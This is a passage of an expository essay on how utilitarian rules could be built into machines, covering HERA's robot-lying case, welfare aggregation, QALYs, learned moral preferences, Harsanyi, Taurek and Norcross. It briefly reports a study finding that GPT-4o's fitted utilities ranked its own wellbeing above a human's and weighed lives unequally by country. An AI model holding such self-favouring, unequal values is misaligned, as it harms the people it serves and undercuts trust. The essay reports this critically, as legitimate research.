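| He experiences it as satisfied | 5 + 6 = 11 | 6 |

A robot may have to decide whether to lie to a man who prefers not to be deceived. It must tell the truth if utility depends on whether his preference is actually satisfied, but it must lie if utility depends only on his experience, because a successful deception leaves him feeling that nobody has deceived him. Both are versions of preference utilitarianism, and the robot applies the same rule to the same facts in each case.

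The choice between total and average welfare makes no difference when the number of people is fixed, because the average is the total divided by the same number for every option. It matters when the agent's choice affects how many people there will be. Ten people with a welfare of 6 each have a total of 60 and an average of 6, while twenty people with a welfare of 4 each have a total of 80 and an average of 4, so an agent maximizing the total would choose the larger population and one maximizing the average would choose the smaller.

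Another open question is whose welfare goes into the total. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, asks which entities count as agents, how to weigh them and how to compare the strength of their preferences. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that only beings capable of pleasure or displeasure have moral status, which would exclude a conscious creature that could feel neither. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare. On Mogensen's view, a sum of welfare leaves out such a being, and including it would require utility to measure something besides welfare.

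Adding new kinds of beings to the total can also mean that their utilities outweigh everyone else's. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds that could have "superhumanly strong claims" to resources, partly because people could mass-produce them. A robot that included such minds in its total might have to favour them over the residents in almost every choice.

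Human utilitarians with different theories recommend roughly similar actions, but according to the LessWrong summary, Shulman and colleagues deny that we can infer the same of machines. They think that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the theories are mostly rationalisations added afterwards. A machine that had only the theory would lack the intuitions that keep human utilitarians' recommendations similar, so the choice of theory could matter more in practice. The argument holds even if moral reasoning plays a larger role than they think, because a human utilitarian hesitates when the theory gives a shocking answer and the program does not.

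### What kind of number the rule needs

Although the theory of welfare leaves much open, the rule itself asks little of the totals. Let T(w) be the total utility of option w. For any number k and any positive number m,

T(w) ≥ T(w′) if and only if m × T(w) + k ≥ m × T(w′) + k

Adding the same constant to every option's total, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, changes no verdict. The zero point is arbitrary, and only the differences between totals matter. In the trolley case, the totals are 4 for throwing the switch and −4 for refraining. Adding 4 gives 8 and 0, and multiplying those by ten gives 80 and 0. Throwing the switch is obligatory with all three pairs of totals.

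Utilities that are added together must show how much better one consequence is than another, not just which is better. Suppose one option has a single good consequence worth 5 and another has two worth 3 each. The second option wins by 6 to 5. If the values were 9 and 4, the order of the individual consequences would be the same, but the first option would win by 9 to 8. A modeller who knows only the order therefore can't tell which option has the higher total.

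Oesterheld notes that a utility function u and its double, 2u, represent one individual's preferences equally well, but using 2u gives that individual more influence in a sum over several people unless everyone else's function is doubled too. He doesn't solve the problem of comparing utilities between people, though he mentions normalising them by confining every function to the interval from 0 to 1.

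### One-sided and two-sided scoring

In HERA, a modeller can also change the balance between two consequences without noticing. Each consequence c adds u(c) to an option's total if it holds and u(¬c) if it doesn't. It can therefore shift the comparison between options by u(c) − u(¬c), and the size of this difference is its effective weight.

In the lying case, Lindner and colleagues score the false belief but not its absence, so it changes the total by −1 − 0 = −1. They score health at 5 and its absence at −5, so health changes the total by 5 − (−5) = 10. Health therefore counts ten times as much as the false belief, although the listed values suggest five times. Their paper doesn't include this calculation, but it follows from their numbers and agrees with their totals of 4 for lying and −5 for honesty, which differ by 10 − 1 = 9.

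With the original numbers, the robot should lie under any consistent way of scoring, so the imbalance doesn't affect the decision. It does if the modeller thinks deception is somewhat worse than health is good, for example if the false belief has a utility of −7 and everything else stays the same.

| Scoring | Lie | Do not lie | Verdict on lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health on both sides, false belief on one | −7 + 5 = −2 | −5 | obligatory |
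| Both on one side | −7 + 5 = −2 | 0 | forbidden |
| Both on both sides | −7 + 5 = −2 | 7 − 5 = 2 | forbidden |

The list of utilities gives 7 for the lie and 5 for health. Under the mixed scoring, the robot has to lie because the 5 counts twice, but someone reading the list would expect it to be honest.

For the utilitarian principle alone, the simplest protection is to give every absence a utility of 0 and assign the whole difference to the consequence itself. But this can conflict with HERA's other principles. For example, the principle of double effect requires the agent to intend something with positive utility, and the bystander at the switch intends that the five not die. If their survival had utility 0, the principle would forbid throwing the switch because the bystander would intend nothing good. A modeller who wants to apply several principles to one model therefore has a reason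 to assign utilities to both a consequence and its absence, and should then do so for every consequence. The trolley model does this, with a difference of 2 for one death and 10 for five deaths, so the ratio is still 1 to 5.

### Setting the numbers by hand

Most of the programs described so far take their utilities from the modeller's or the user's judgment. Anyone can read numbers set by hand and test how much they matter. In the trolley case, the exact figures are irrelevant as long as deaths on either track are scored alike; the bystander should throw the switch whenever five deaths are worse than one. A disagreement about how bad deception is can change the answer in the lying case, as the mixed scoring shows. A modeller can run the program with several values to find where the answer changes.

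This kind of test can reveal that a number is doubtful, but it can't find a consequence that nobody entered. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more generally that a simple measure of value inevitably leaves out many unstated constraints and dependencies, and that people, like AI agents, then tend to maximise the measure instead of the value it stood for. If the robot measures Mr. Smith's health by the number of steps he takes, it has reason to make him walk on a sprained ankle.

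### Official and medical valuations

A modeller who distrusts private judgment can use numbers from health economics. A year in full health counts as 1 quality-adjusted life year (QALY), being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health falls in between. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 amount to 7 QALYs. If regular exercise raised Mr. Smith's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7 for ten years, it would be worth 1 QALY.

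One way to measure these weights is to ask people about gambles. In the "standard gamble", a person chooses between living with a condition for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills. The researcher varies the chance of success until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 80 per cent, the condition has a weight of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This weight shows how far the condition lies between death and full health, which a ranking alone would not show.

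Unlike HERA's +5, the QALY has a stated unit and is calculated by a known method. It also settles some free variables by convention. A year of full health counts the same for everyone, and welfare counts only to the extent that it affects people's answers about health. Those answers come from people imagining an illness or living with one, and the two groups may disagree.

The QALY does not account for Mr. Smith's false belief. A modeller who enters 1 QALY for his health still has to choose by hand how many QALYs to subtract for a lie. The same is true of privacy, fairness between residents and most of what a care robot has to weigh apart from illness and death.

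### Learning from choices

Learning could in principle cover all of these. HERA's robot, which updates its beliefs about utilities from praise and condemnation, is a modest example. More recent work fits utilities to large numbers of choices.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking habits before diagnosis. One of the models they use gives each feature F a weight β and relates the differences between patients A and B to the odds of choosing A:

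ln(probability of A / probability of B) = Σ β × (A's value for F − B's value for F), summed over all features F

For example, suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each extra year of life and 0.3 for each child (both numbers are invented). Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, and B has two more children than A. A's score is higher than B's by 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so the model predicts that this person picks A about 60 per cent of the time. Training estimates the weights from observed choices.

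Participants made 60 comparisons in each of three to five sessions within about two weeks. Keswani and colleagues showed six comparisons twice in every session to see whether people stuck to their answers. The 404 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when the features were evenly divided, which is when a robot would most need guidance.

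Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how far the models agreed. For 153 participants, both the answers and the fitted models were relatively unstable. Individually trained neural networks predicted these people's choices much less accurately than those of the 147 who were stable on both counts. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. A version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's answers together showed a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. Predictions for the least stable participants also tended to get worse over time.

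Whether to follow the earlier or the later answers depends on why they changed. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features. The later choices are the better guide if these participants had worked out what they cared about, but the earlier ones are better if they had got tired. It is impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues want future studies to collect people's reasons as well. Their participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases over a matter of days. Doctors might be steadier, and answers might change more over longer periods.

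Several of the same researchers had already raised doubts about the method in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), for which they interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. They question the assumption that people have stable preferences and well-defined utility functions in moral matters. If people don't have such functions, better statistical methods will not recover them.

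Even a perfectly accurate model of these choices would not give a utilitarian the right numbers. Participants judged who *should* get the kidney, and some may have ranked a patient lower for past violence, even though that patient might benefit as much from the transplant as anyone else. The learned score combines welfare with desert and whatever else people think relevant, so a program that maximised it would not be maximising welfare alone, as the utilitarian principle requires.

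The learned scores of different people also lack a common unit. In the kidney model, doubling all of a person's weights leaves the ranking of patients unchanged but makes the predicted choices more decisive. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently someone chooses rather than how much is at stake for them. If a program added the scores of several people, the most consistent choosers would have the most influence.

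Designers could also take utilities from a language model, which is trained on a great deal of human writing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined what utilities this would produce. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, then fitted utilities to the choices. The fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

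Utilities can be coherent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that in the utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny valuing one country's people above another's. These utilities describe the models' forced choices between short texts, which may not match what the models would do in a real situation. Even so, the utilities are a poor basis for a rule that is supposed to count everyone equally.

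The fitted curves also depart from utilitarian addition. To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of N units as a × ln(N) + b. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds a × ln 2, the same as going from 1 life to 2. A utilitarian who counts lives equally would value the ten additional lives ten times as much as the one.

Mazeika and colleagues propose correcting such values by retraining a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, and they report that this reduced political bias. They simulated the assembly using profiles drawn from United States census data, so the corrected utilities still did not come from actual citizens' choices.

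A designer might combine all of these sources, taking the utilities for health from QALYs, those for lies from learned choices and the rest from personal judgment. Changing the unit of the whole total does not affect the rule's verdict, but multiplying only the learned part by ten could reverse it. Somebody therefore has to decide what learned score for deception equals Mr. Smith's 1 QALY in size.

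## Comparing harms and benefits

A common unit can also be missing when the gains and losses belong to different people. Suppose an option raises Ann's welfare by 3 points and lowers Ben's by 2, and the only alternative leaves both as they are. If their points are worth the same, the total change is 3 − 2 = 1 and the option is obligatory. If one of Ben's points is worth two of Ann's, the total change in her units is 3 − 4 = −1 and the option is forbidden. The option becomes forbidden once one of Ben's points is worth more than 1.5 of Ann's. The choices Ann and Ben would each make for themselves are consistent with both calculations.

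### A unit for different people

The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that observation could settle how much one person's harm weighs against another's benefit. In the 1930s he argued that people's choices show how each person ranks options, but that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. He told of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's system because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an "untouchable". Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think science could refute him. He thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption.

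Much of economics can do without that assumption. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng gives the examples of deriving demand curves and working out when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Questions about distribution do need comparisons, and Ng defends them using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If an option raises Ann's happiness by three such steps and lowers Ben's by two, its benefits outweigh its harms. An experimenter could at least look for such a unit. But counting one step equally for everyone is still an assumption, and it gives more influence on the total to people who notice finer differences in mood, because they have more steps between misery and bliss.

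Oesterheld suggests rescaling everyone's utilities to the interval from 0 to 1, which makes no appeal to feelings. If Ann's scale ran over 30 points and Ben's over 10, her gain of 3 would become 3/30 = 0.1 and his loss of 2 would become 2/10 = 0.2, so the option would be forbidden. This method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes, which is hard to believe when one person's outcomes range from a dull afternoon to a pleasant one and another's include death.

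### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, conceded that the older idea of summing measurable satisfactions had not survived criticism from economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto. He reached a sum by another route, from three premises about gambles:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.
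2. Society, or a moral observer judging on its behalf, also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

A case with two people shows why these premises lead to addition. By the third premise, the social value of an outcome can depend only on Ann's utility a and Ben's utility b, so we can write it V(a, b), with V(0, 0) set at 0. Compare two coin tosses. One leads to (a, b) or to (0, 0), and the other leads to (a, 0) or to (0, b). Ann's expected utility is a/2 in both and Ben's is b/2 in both, so each of them is indifferent. Society must then be indifferent as well, which by the second premise means

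½ V(a, b) + ½ V(0, 0) = ½ V(a, 0) + ½ V(0, b)

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). A similar comparison, between a chance p of (a, 0) and the certainty of (pa, 0), shows that V(a, 0) grows in proportion to a. The social value therefore has the form

V(a, b) = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The argument assumes that all the outcomes it mentions are possible. A slightly stronger third premise, that society prefers an option if somebody prefers it and nobody objects, makes the weights positive.

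The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are relative to each other. With equal weights, Ann's gain of 3 outweighs Ben's loss of 2, but if Ben's weight is twice Ann's, it doesn't. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a forum post, compares the result to an election in which everybody votes but some votes count for more. Equal weights require a further assumption, which Harsanyi thought rationality supplied, because an impartial judge would imagine having an equal chance of being in anyone's position. For Ann and Ben that gives ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5, so the judge would choose the option. But the judge must first put life as Ann and life as Ben on one scale, and Robbins had questioned that comparison. Harsanyi held that the weights have an objective basis only to the extent that we know enough facts about the people concerned, and otherwise rest on value judgments.

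Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a different doubt, about whether the utilities in the theorem measure welfare. They represent preferences between gambles, and for a cautious person they may not rise in proportion to welfare. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a certain welfare of 4 and a coin toss between 16 and 0. If a welfare of 0 has utility 0, the utility of 16 must be twice the utility of 4, although the welfare is four times as great. Harsanyi's formula adds utilities, so it yields the utilitarian's sum of welfare only on the extra assumption that rational people are neutral about risks to their own welfare.

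The second premise has critics too. If a hospital has one dose of a medicine and Ann and Ben need it equally, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that a society maximising expected utility can't count the coin toss as better, because if giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, tossing a coin between them is also exactly as good.

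### Who bears the loss

Once the weights are fixed, the sum does not depend on who gains and who loses. Suppose an option would raise Ann's welfare from 20 to 23 and lower Ben's from 3 to 1. The total would rise from 23 to 24, and it would rise by the same amount if Ann and Ben swapped places. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, could add the square roots of people's welfare instead. The sum would then fall from 4.47 + 1.73 = 6.20 to 4.80 + 1 = 5.80, so the agent could not take the option.

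John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person. Ann can reasonably accept an hour of pain at the dentist's to avoid a week of toothache, because she gets the benefit. If Ben suffers the hour of pain so that Ann avoids the toothache, he gets nothing in return. Utilitarians reply that a toothache is equally bad whoever has it, so an impartial agent has no reason to allow it merely because preventing it would cause someone else a smaller pain.

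A designer might also want a harm to count for more than a benefit of the same size. The simplest way is to multiply every loss by a number k greater than 1 before adding. With k = 2, Ann's gain of 3 and Ben's loss of 2 come to 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the agent leaves things as they are. If the option were already in force, undoing it would mean a loss of 3 for Ann and a gain of 2 for Ben. The total would be 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, so the agent would again leave things as they are. An agent that weights losses therefore tends to preserve whatever arrangement it finds. Without the weighting, the total is 1 for adopting the option and −1 for undoing it, so the utilitarian agent ends up with the same arrangement wherever it starts.

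Giving extra weight to suffering rather than to losses avoids this result, because whether Ben is in pain doesn't depend on where the comparison begins. Neither kind of weight amounts to a constraint against causing harm. If a modeller multiplies all the negative utilities in the trolley case by k, throwing the switch totals 5 − k and refraining totals 1 − 5k. Throwing the switch has the higher total for every positive k, because the weight applies equally to deaths on either track.

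### Whether separate losses add up

These disputes assume that welfare comes in amounts that can be added across people. The philosopher Jacob Nebel (not HERA's Bernhard Nebel) asks whether it does. Mass and length are additive. The masses of two separate objects, for example, add up to the mass of the whole they make up. But there seems to be no such thing as the sum of the beauty of two statues, or of the hardness of a diamond and a piece of talc. If welfare is additive like mass, there should be some operation on two people's lives that corresponds to putting two objects on one scale.

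Taurek (1977) argues in *Should the Numbers Count?* that the sum of different people's losses has no moral importance. He imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. The utilitarian principle requires saving the five unless the one has much more to lose or matters greatly to others. Taurek thinks there is no duty to save the five.

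Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs instead to David, the one person who needs all of it. If someone urged David to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one, he could reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and theirs would be worse for them. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug without wronging anyone. Taurek then argues that if David may favour himself, another owner with no special obligation to the five may also favour David, and so may save him simply because he likes him. If the owner had a duty to save the five, merely liking David would not cancel it, just as it would not cancel a contract to give them the drug.

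Taurek thinks an owner who has no favourite should toss a coin, which gives all six people an even chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because he cares about the value he would lose. With people, he cares about what each of them would lose, and nobody's loss grows when others die too. Similarly, many people's mild headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

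A utilitarian can reject the first step. The principle gives David's life no extra weight because it is his, so it requires him to hand over the drug. Someone who finds that too demanding can instead reject the step from David to the other owner. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) restates that step with a choice between saving X's life and saving Y's arm. Perhaps Y may keep his arm, but he would lose it by saving X, and we would lose nothing. Taurek answers that we may care about Y's welfare as much as Y does. That explains why a friend of Y's might be excused, but a machine with no friends has no such attachment, and the permission to avoid a terrible sacrifice seems to belong to the person who would make it.

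*Counting Years of Life* (2026) tries to keep the spirit of Taurek's view while avoiding its least plausible results. It considers how many years a person can expect to live instead of how many people are at risk, which would let an agent save a child over someone with a few months left. But if all six people in the drug case are the same age, the agent can favor the five on this basis only by adding up the years of different people, and Taurek could ask who suffers that larger loss.

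### One large harm against many small ones

People who would save five lives rather than one may still refuse to add up harms that differ greatly in size. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. The equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the rescuers must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait.

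Scanlon thinks the rescuers should save Jones at once, however many people are watching. Adding up welfare gives a different answer if the audience is large enough. If waiting lowers Jones's welfare by 10,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.01, the rescuers should wait once there are more than a million viewers. Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's view, and suspects that it appeals mainly to philosophers at Harvard.

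The answer fits Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Only individuals' complaints count as grounds for rejection, and one compares them in pairs. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's complaint about the shocks, so Jones's is stronger in every comparison. But comparing in pairs can give the wrong result when a risk of harm is spread across many people. Suppose an agent can save either one man's leg or the life of one person among forty million, and nobody knows which of the forty million is in danger. If each of them may complain only of a tiny risk, the man's complaint about losing his leg is stronger than each of theirs, so the agent saves the leg and lets somebody die.

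Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, looks for a position between adding up all claims and adding up none. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is meant to explain both judgments. As Patrick Tomlin sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*, everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, and claims compete if the agent can't satisfy them together. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim against it. The agent chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims.

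Suppose a claim is relevant if it has at least a tenth of the strength of its strongest competitor, and saving someone from death has a strength of 100. Claims of 40 to escape paralysis are relevant, so three of them win by 120 to 100. Claims of 1 to escape a sore throat are not relevant, so a billion of them count for nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

Voorhoeve's *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* derives the cut-off from the idea that each person may give some extra weight to their own interests. A person may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but must put up with a sore throat if that would save the stranger. An impartial agent that considers each person's perspective therefore finds that everyone facing a sore throat agrees the stranger comes first, and it should respect this unanimous verdict. People facing the loss of an arm need not agree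 to this, so the agent may settle the conflict by adding up the harms on each side.

Taurek and Voorhoeve both start from each person's perspective, but Voorhoeve uses it only to decide which claims to add together. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose work Voorhoeve builds on, sets the cut-off higher. She holds that even 10,000 people's claims to escape paraplegia can't together outweigh one person's claim to escape death. Voorhoeve finds it absurd to require Britain's National Health Service to follow such a rule.

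Mixed groups are a problem for limited aggregation. Suppose an agent can help only one of two hospital wards, and the one-tenth cut-off still applies.

| | East ward | West ward | Ward to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 claims of 5 = 150 | 3 claims of 40 = 120 | East |
| After new arrivals | 2 new claims of 100 = 200 | 120 + 1 new claim of 90 = 210 | West |

East wins at first because its thirty small claims of 5 count, each being more than a tenth of West's strongest claim of 40. Then two patients with claims of 100 arrive in East, and one with a claim of 90 arrives in West. The small claims are now less than a tenth of West's strongest claim, so they no longer count, and West wins by 210 to 200. East loses its lead even though it gained more claims than West, and stronger ones.

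The philosopher Joe Horton argued that every limited view faces either this kind of reversal or one in which two losing groups combined beat two winning groups combined. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, agrees that the reversal in the wards would be devastating but thinks a limited view can avoid it. Hart regards the second kind as unavoidable but tolerable. Full addition avoids both, because the two larger sums always add up to more than the two smaller ones.

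### Norcross's defence of summing

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people with mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He argues that a consequentialist should allow the killing if there are enough headaches, accepting the conclusion that the limited views try to avoid.

Norcross argues that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to enough mutilations being worse than one death. On this view, one death is better than a certain number of mutilations, which are better than a larger number of lesser injuries, and so on down to an enormous number of headaches. If "better than" is transitive (whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z), then one death is better than that many headaches.

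Someone who rejects the conclusion can deny one of the links. The most likely one is the top link, between mutilation and death, but a person who thinks one death is worse than any number of mutilations must prefer the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe to a single death. Norcross doubts that anyone who considers this seriously believes it. The general argument also has a gap. Even if enough instances of any harm short of the worst outweigh some slightly greater harm, the steps might keep shrinking and never reach death, just as the sequence ½, ⅔, ¾, … never reaches 1. This gap doesn't help against a short chain of named injuries, because someone who rejects the conclusion still has to say which link fails.

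The other way out is to deny transitivity. Norcross shows the problem with this using a three-car trolley heading for a fork. The driver can send all the cars left, killing one person; down the middle, breaking a million people's legs; or right, giving ten billion people mild headaches. If he does nothing, one car goes down each track and all three harms occur. Suppose one death is better than a million broken legs, the broken legs are better than ten billion headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Then each of the three routes is worse than another, doing nothing is worse than all of them, and the driver has no permissible option. A programmer can't express these judgments as numbers in HERA, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle.

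A puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn gives some support to intransitivity. A man wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up one setting, and he can't feel the difference. Each step seems to leave him better off, but at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all the money to get back to 0. Norcross answers that the man can't be equally comfortable at every pair of neighbouring settings. He goes from not screaming at 0 to screaming a lot at 1,000, so some of the steps must make him worse off even if he doesn't notice.

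Norcross also appeals to the common view that it is sometimes better to raise a speed limit, even though a few more people die and most drivers gain only convenience. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he adds an argument from risk. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. Five million people each running that risk is better than all of them having a moderate headache for a day. One death is therefore better than five million such headaches.

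In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument rests on a false assumption and that his analogy is dubious. Drivers do at least differ from the person killed to cure the headaches, since each driver runs a small risk and shares in the convenience, whereas the innocent person gains nothing. The argument from risk is harder to dismiss on that ground, but a contractualist who discounts each complaint by its probability would reject its opening claim and save the one person from certain death, even though this would lead to about four more deaths than necessary.

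### Options that no ranking covers

In the comparisons so far, either one option has been better or the two have been equally good. Many philosophers think that some pairs of options fit neither description. Suppose a care robot can take Mr. Smith to a concert or to see an old friend, and neither afternoon seems better than the other. Then the organisers of the concert add free tea, which makes it slightly better than before. If the original concert and the visit had been equally good, the concert with tea would now be better than the visit. Yet it may still seem no better. If it is in fact no better, the original options were not equally good, and since neither was better than the other, none of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) held between them. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

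Taurek's view has the same structure. He would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, and he would do the same if a sixth person could be saved along with the five. If the two options in each case were exactly equally good, saving six would be no better than saving five, even though it is better for the sixth person and worse for nobody.

One reply to the argument is that the robot simply doesn't know which afternoon is better, and a little tea isn't enough to remove its doubt. If so, the modeller can keep using single numbers and treat the difficulty as one of measurement. Another reply, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is that the options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". If either Chang or the defenders of incomparability are right, single numbers misrepresent the options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater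 than the other.

Sen distinguished two ideas of a best choice, which can differ when some options can't be ranked against each other. An option is maximal if no available option is better than it, and optimal if it is at least as good as every available option. Every optimal option is maximal, but the reverse need not hold. Sen illustrated this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Both are still maximal, while starving is not, because eating from either haystack is better. A donkey that looks for a maximal option will therefore eat from one of them.

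Norcross applies the same distinction to permissibility. Suppose killing the innocent person and leaving the headaches are incomparable. If a permissible act must be at least as good as every alternative, both options are forbidden. If it only needs to have no better alternative, both are permitted. Someone who wants to forbid the killing and allow the headaches therefore has to say that the killing is worse.

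HERA's fifth definition gives both a maximal and an optimal version of the rule. Lindner and colleagues' wording permits an option if no alternative yields more utility, which makes it maximal. Their formula uses ≥, so it requires the option to yield at least as much utility as every alternative, which makes it optimal. The two versions agree in HERA because every total is a whole number, and any two whole numbers can be ranked. A programmer who replaced the totals with a partial ranking, in which some options can't be compared, would have to choose between them. The maximal version is safer for a robot because it always permits at least one option when the list is finite and the ranking contains no circles.

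The rule also permits more than it appears to when choices come one after another. Suppose the robot has a ticket for the concert with tea. It may exchange the ticket for the visit, which is no worse, and then exchange the visit for the concert without tea, which is no worse than the visit. After these two permitted exchanges, Mr. Smith has a plainly worse afternoon than the one he started with.

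### HERA's Pareto principle

The Pareto principle, another of HERA's rules, avoids trade-offs altogether. It permits every option that no available option dominates. Lindner and colleagues say that one option dominates another if it has all the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and either has an additional good consequence or lacks one of the other's bad ones.

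In the trolley case, the one person lives only if the agent refrains, and the five live only if it throws the switch. Neither option dominates the other, so both are permissible. The same holds in the lying case, where lying causes a false belief and honesty loses the health that the lie would secure. In the boat case, the biggest person drowns either way, and throwing him overboard saves three others without causing further harm. Throwing him overboard therefore dominates letting the boat sink and is the only permissible option.

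Since a dominated option always has a lower total than the one that dominates it, the Pareto principle permits everything that the utilitarian principle permits and often more. It depends only on whether each consequence is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. Doubling Ben's scale or putting five million people on the main track instead of five would therefore not change what it permits. In another of Lindner and colleagues' models, a robot must either bake a cake, with a utility of −1, or kill three people, with a utility of −3. The Pareto principle permits both. Lindner and colleagues also cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult.

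Economists usually apply Pareto's idea to people, so one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. HERA applies it to consequences, which makes it stricter about trade-offs within one person's life. Suppose Mr. Smith is better off on balance for having been deceived, and the lie affects no one else. The lie is then better under the economists' version but not under HERA's, because his false belief is a separate bad consequence.

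The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the consequences. Suppose someone described the boat case with two consequences, "only the biggest person dies" and "all four die", with utilities of −1 and −4. Each option would then have one bad consequence that the other lacks, so neither would dominate, and letting the boat sink would become permissible. The utilitarian rule would still forbid it, because −4 is lower than −1.

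Sen proposed a way of comparing people that lies between full addition and the Pareto principle. The modeller enters a range of exchange rates between Ann's units and Ben's, and ranks one option above another only if its total is higher at every rate in the range. Suppose one of Ben's points is worth between 1 and 2 of Ann's. If an option gives Ann a gain of 3 and Ben a loss of 2, the total change runs from 1 down to −1, so the method doesn't settle whether the option is better. If her gain were 5, the total would run from 3 to 1, and the option would be better at every rate. A single rate gives the utilitarian ranking, while a range that includes every positive rate gives the Pareto ranking. Narrowing that full range even slightly can therefore settle some of the conflicts that the Pareto principle leaves open.

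## Uncertain outcomes and other agents' choices

Even after a designer has decided how to weigh Ann's welfare against Ben's, the agent has to know how each option will affect them. In a causal agency model, the structural equations give every option exactly one outcome. Real agents rarely know what that outcome will be, and for them the utilitarian principle can mean either of two rules. One compares the options' actual consequences, and the other compares their expected utilities, which weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

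### The doctor with three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case in which the two rules lead to different choices. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial one and −100 to John's death. For simplicity, it treats the relief from drug A as certain.

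| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Drug A is not the best drug in either column, so the rule about actual consequences forbids it, and Jill knows this before she writes the prescription. The rule about expected utility requires her to prescribe A. We would blame Jill for prescribing B even if John recovered, and she can't act on the advice to prescribe whichever drug is the cure.

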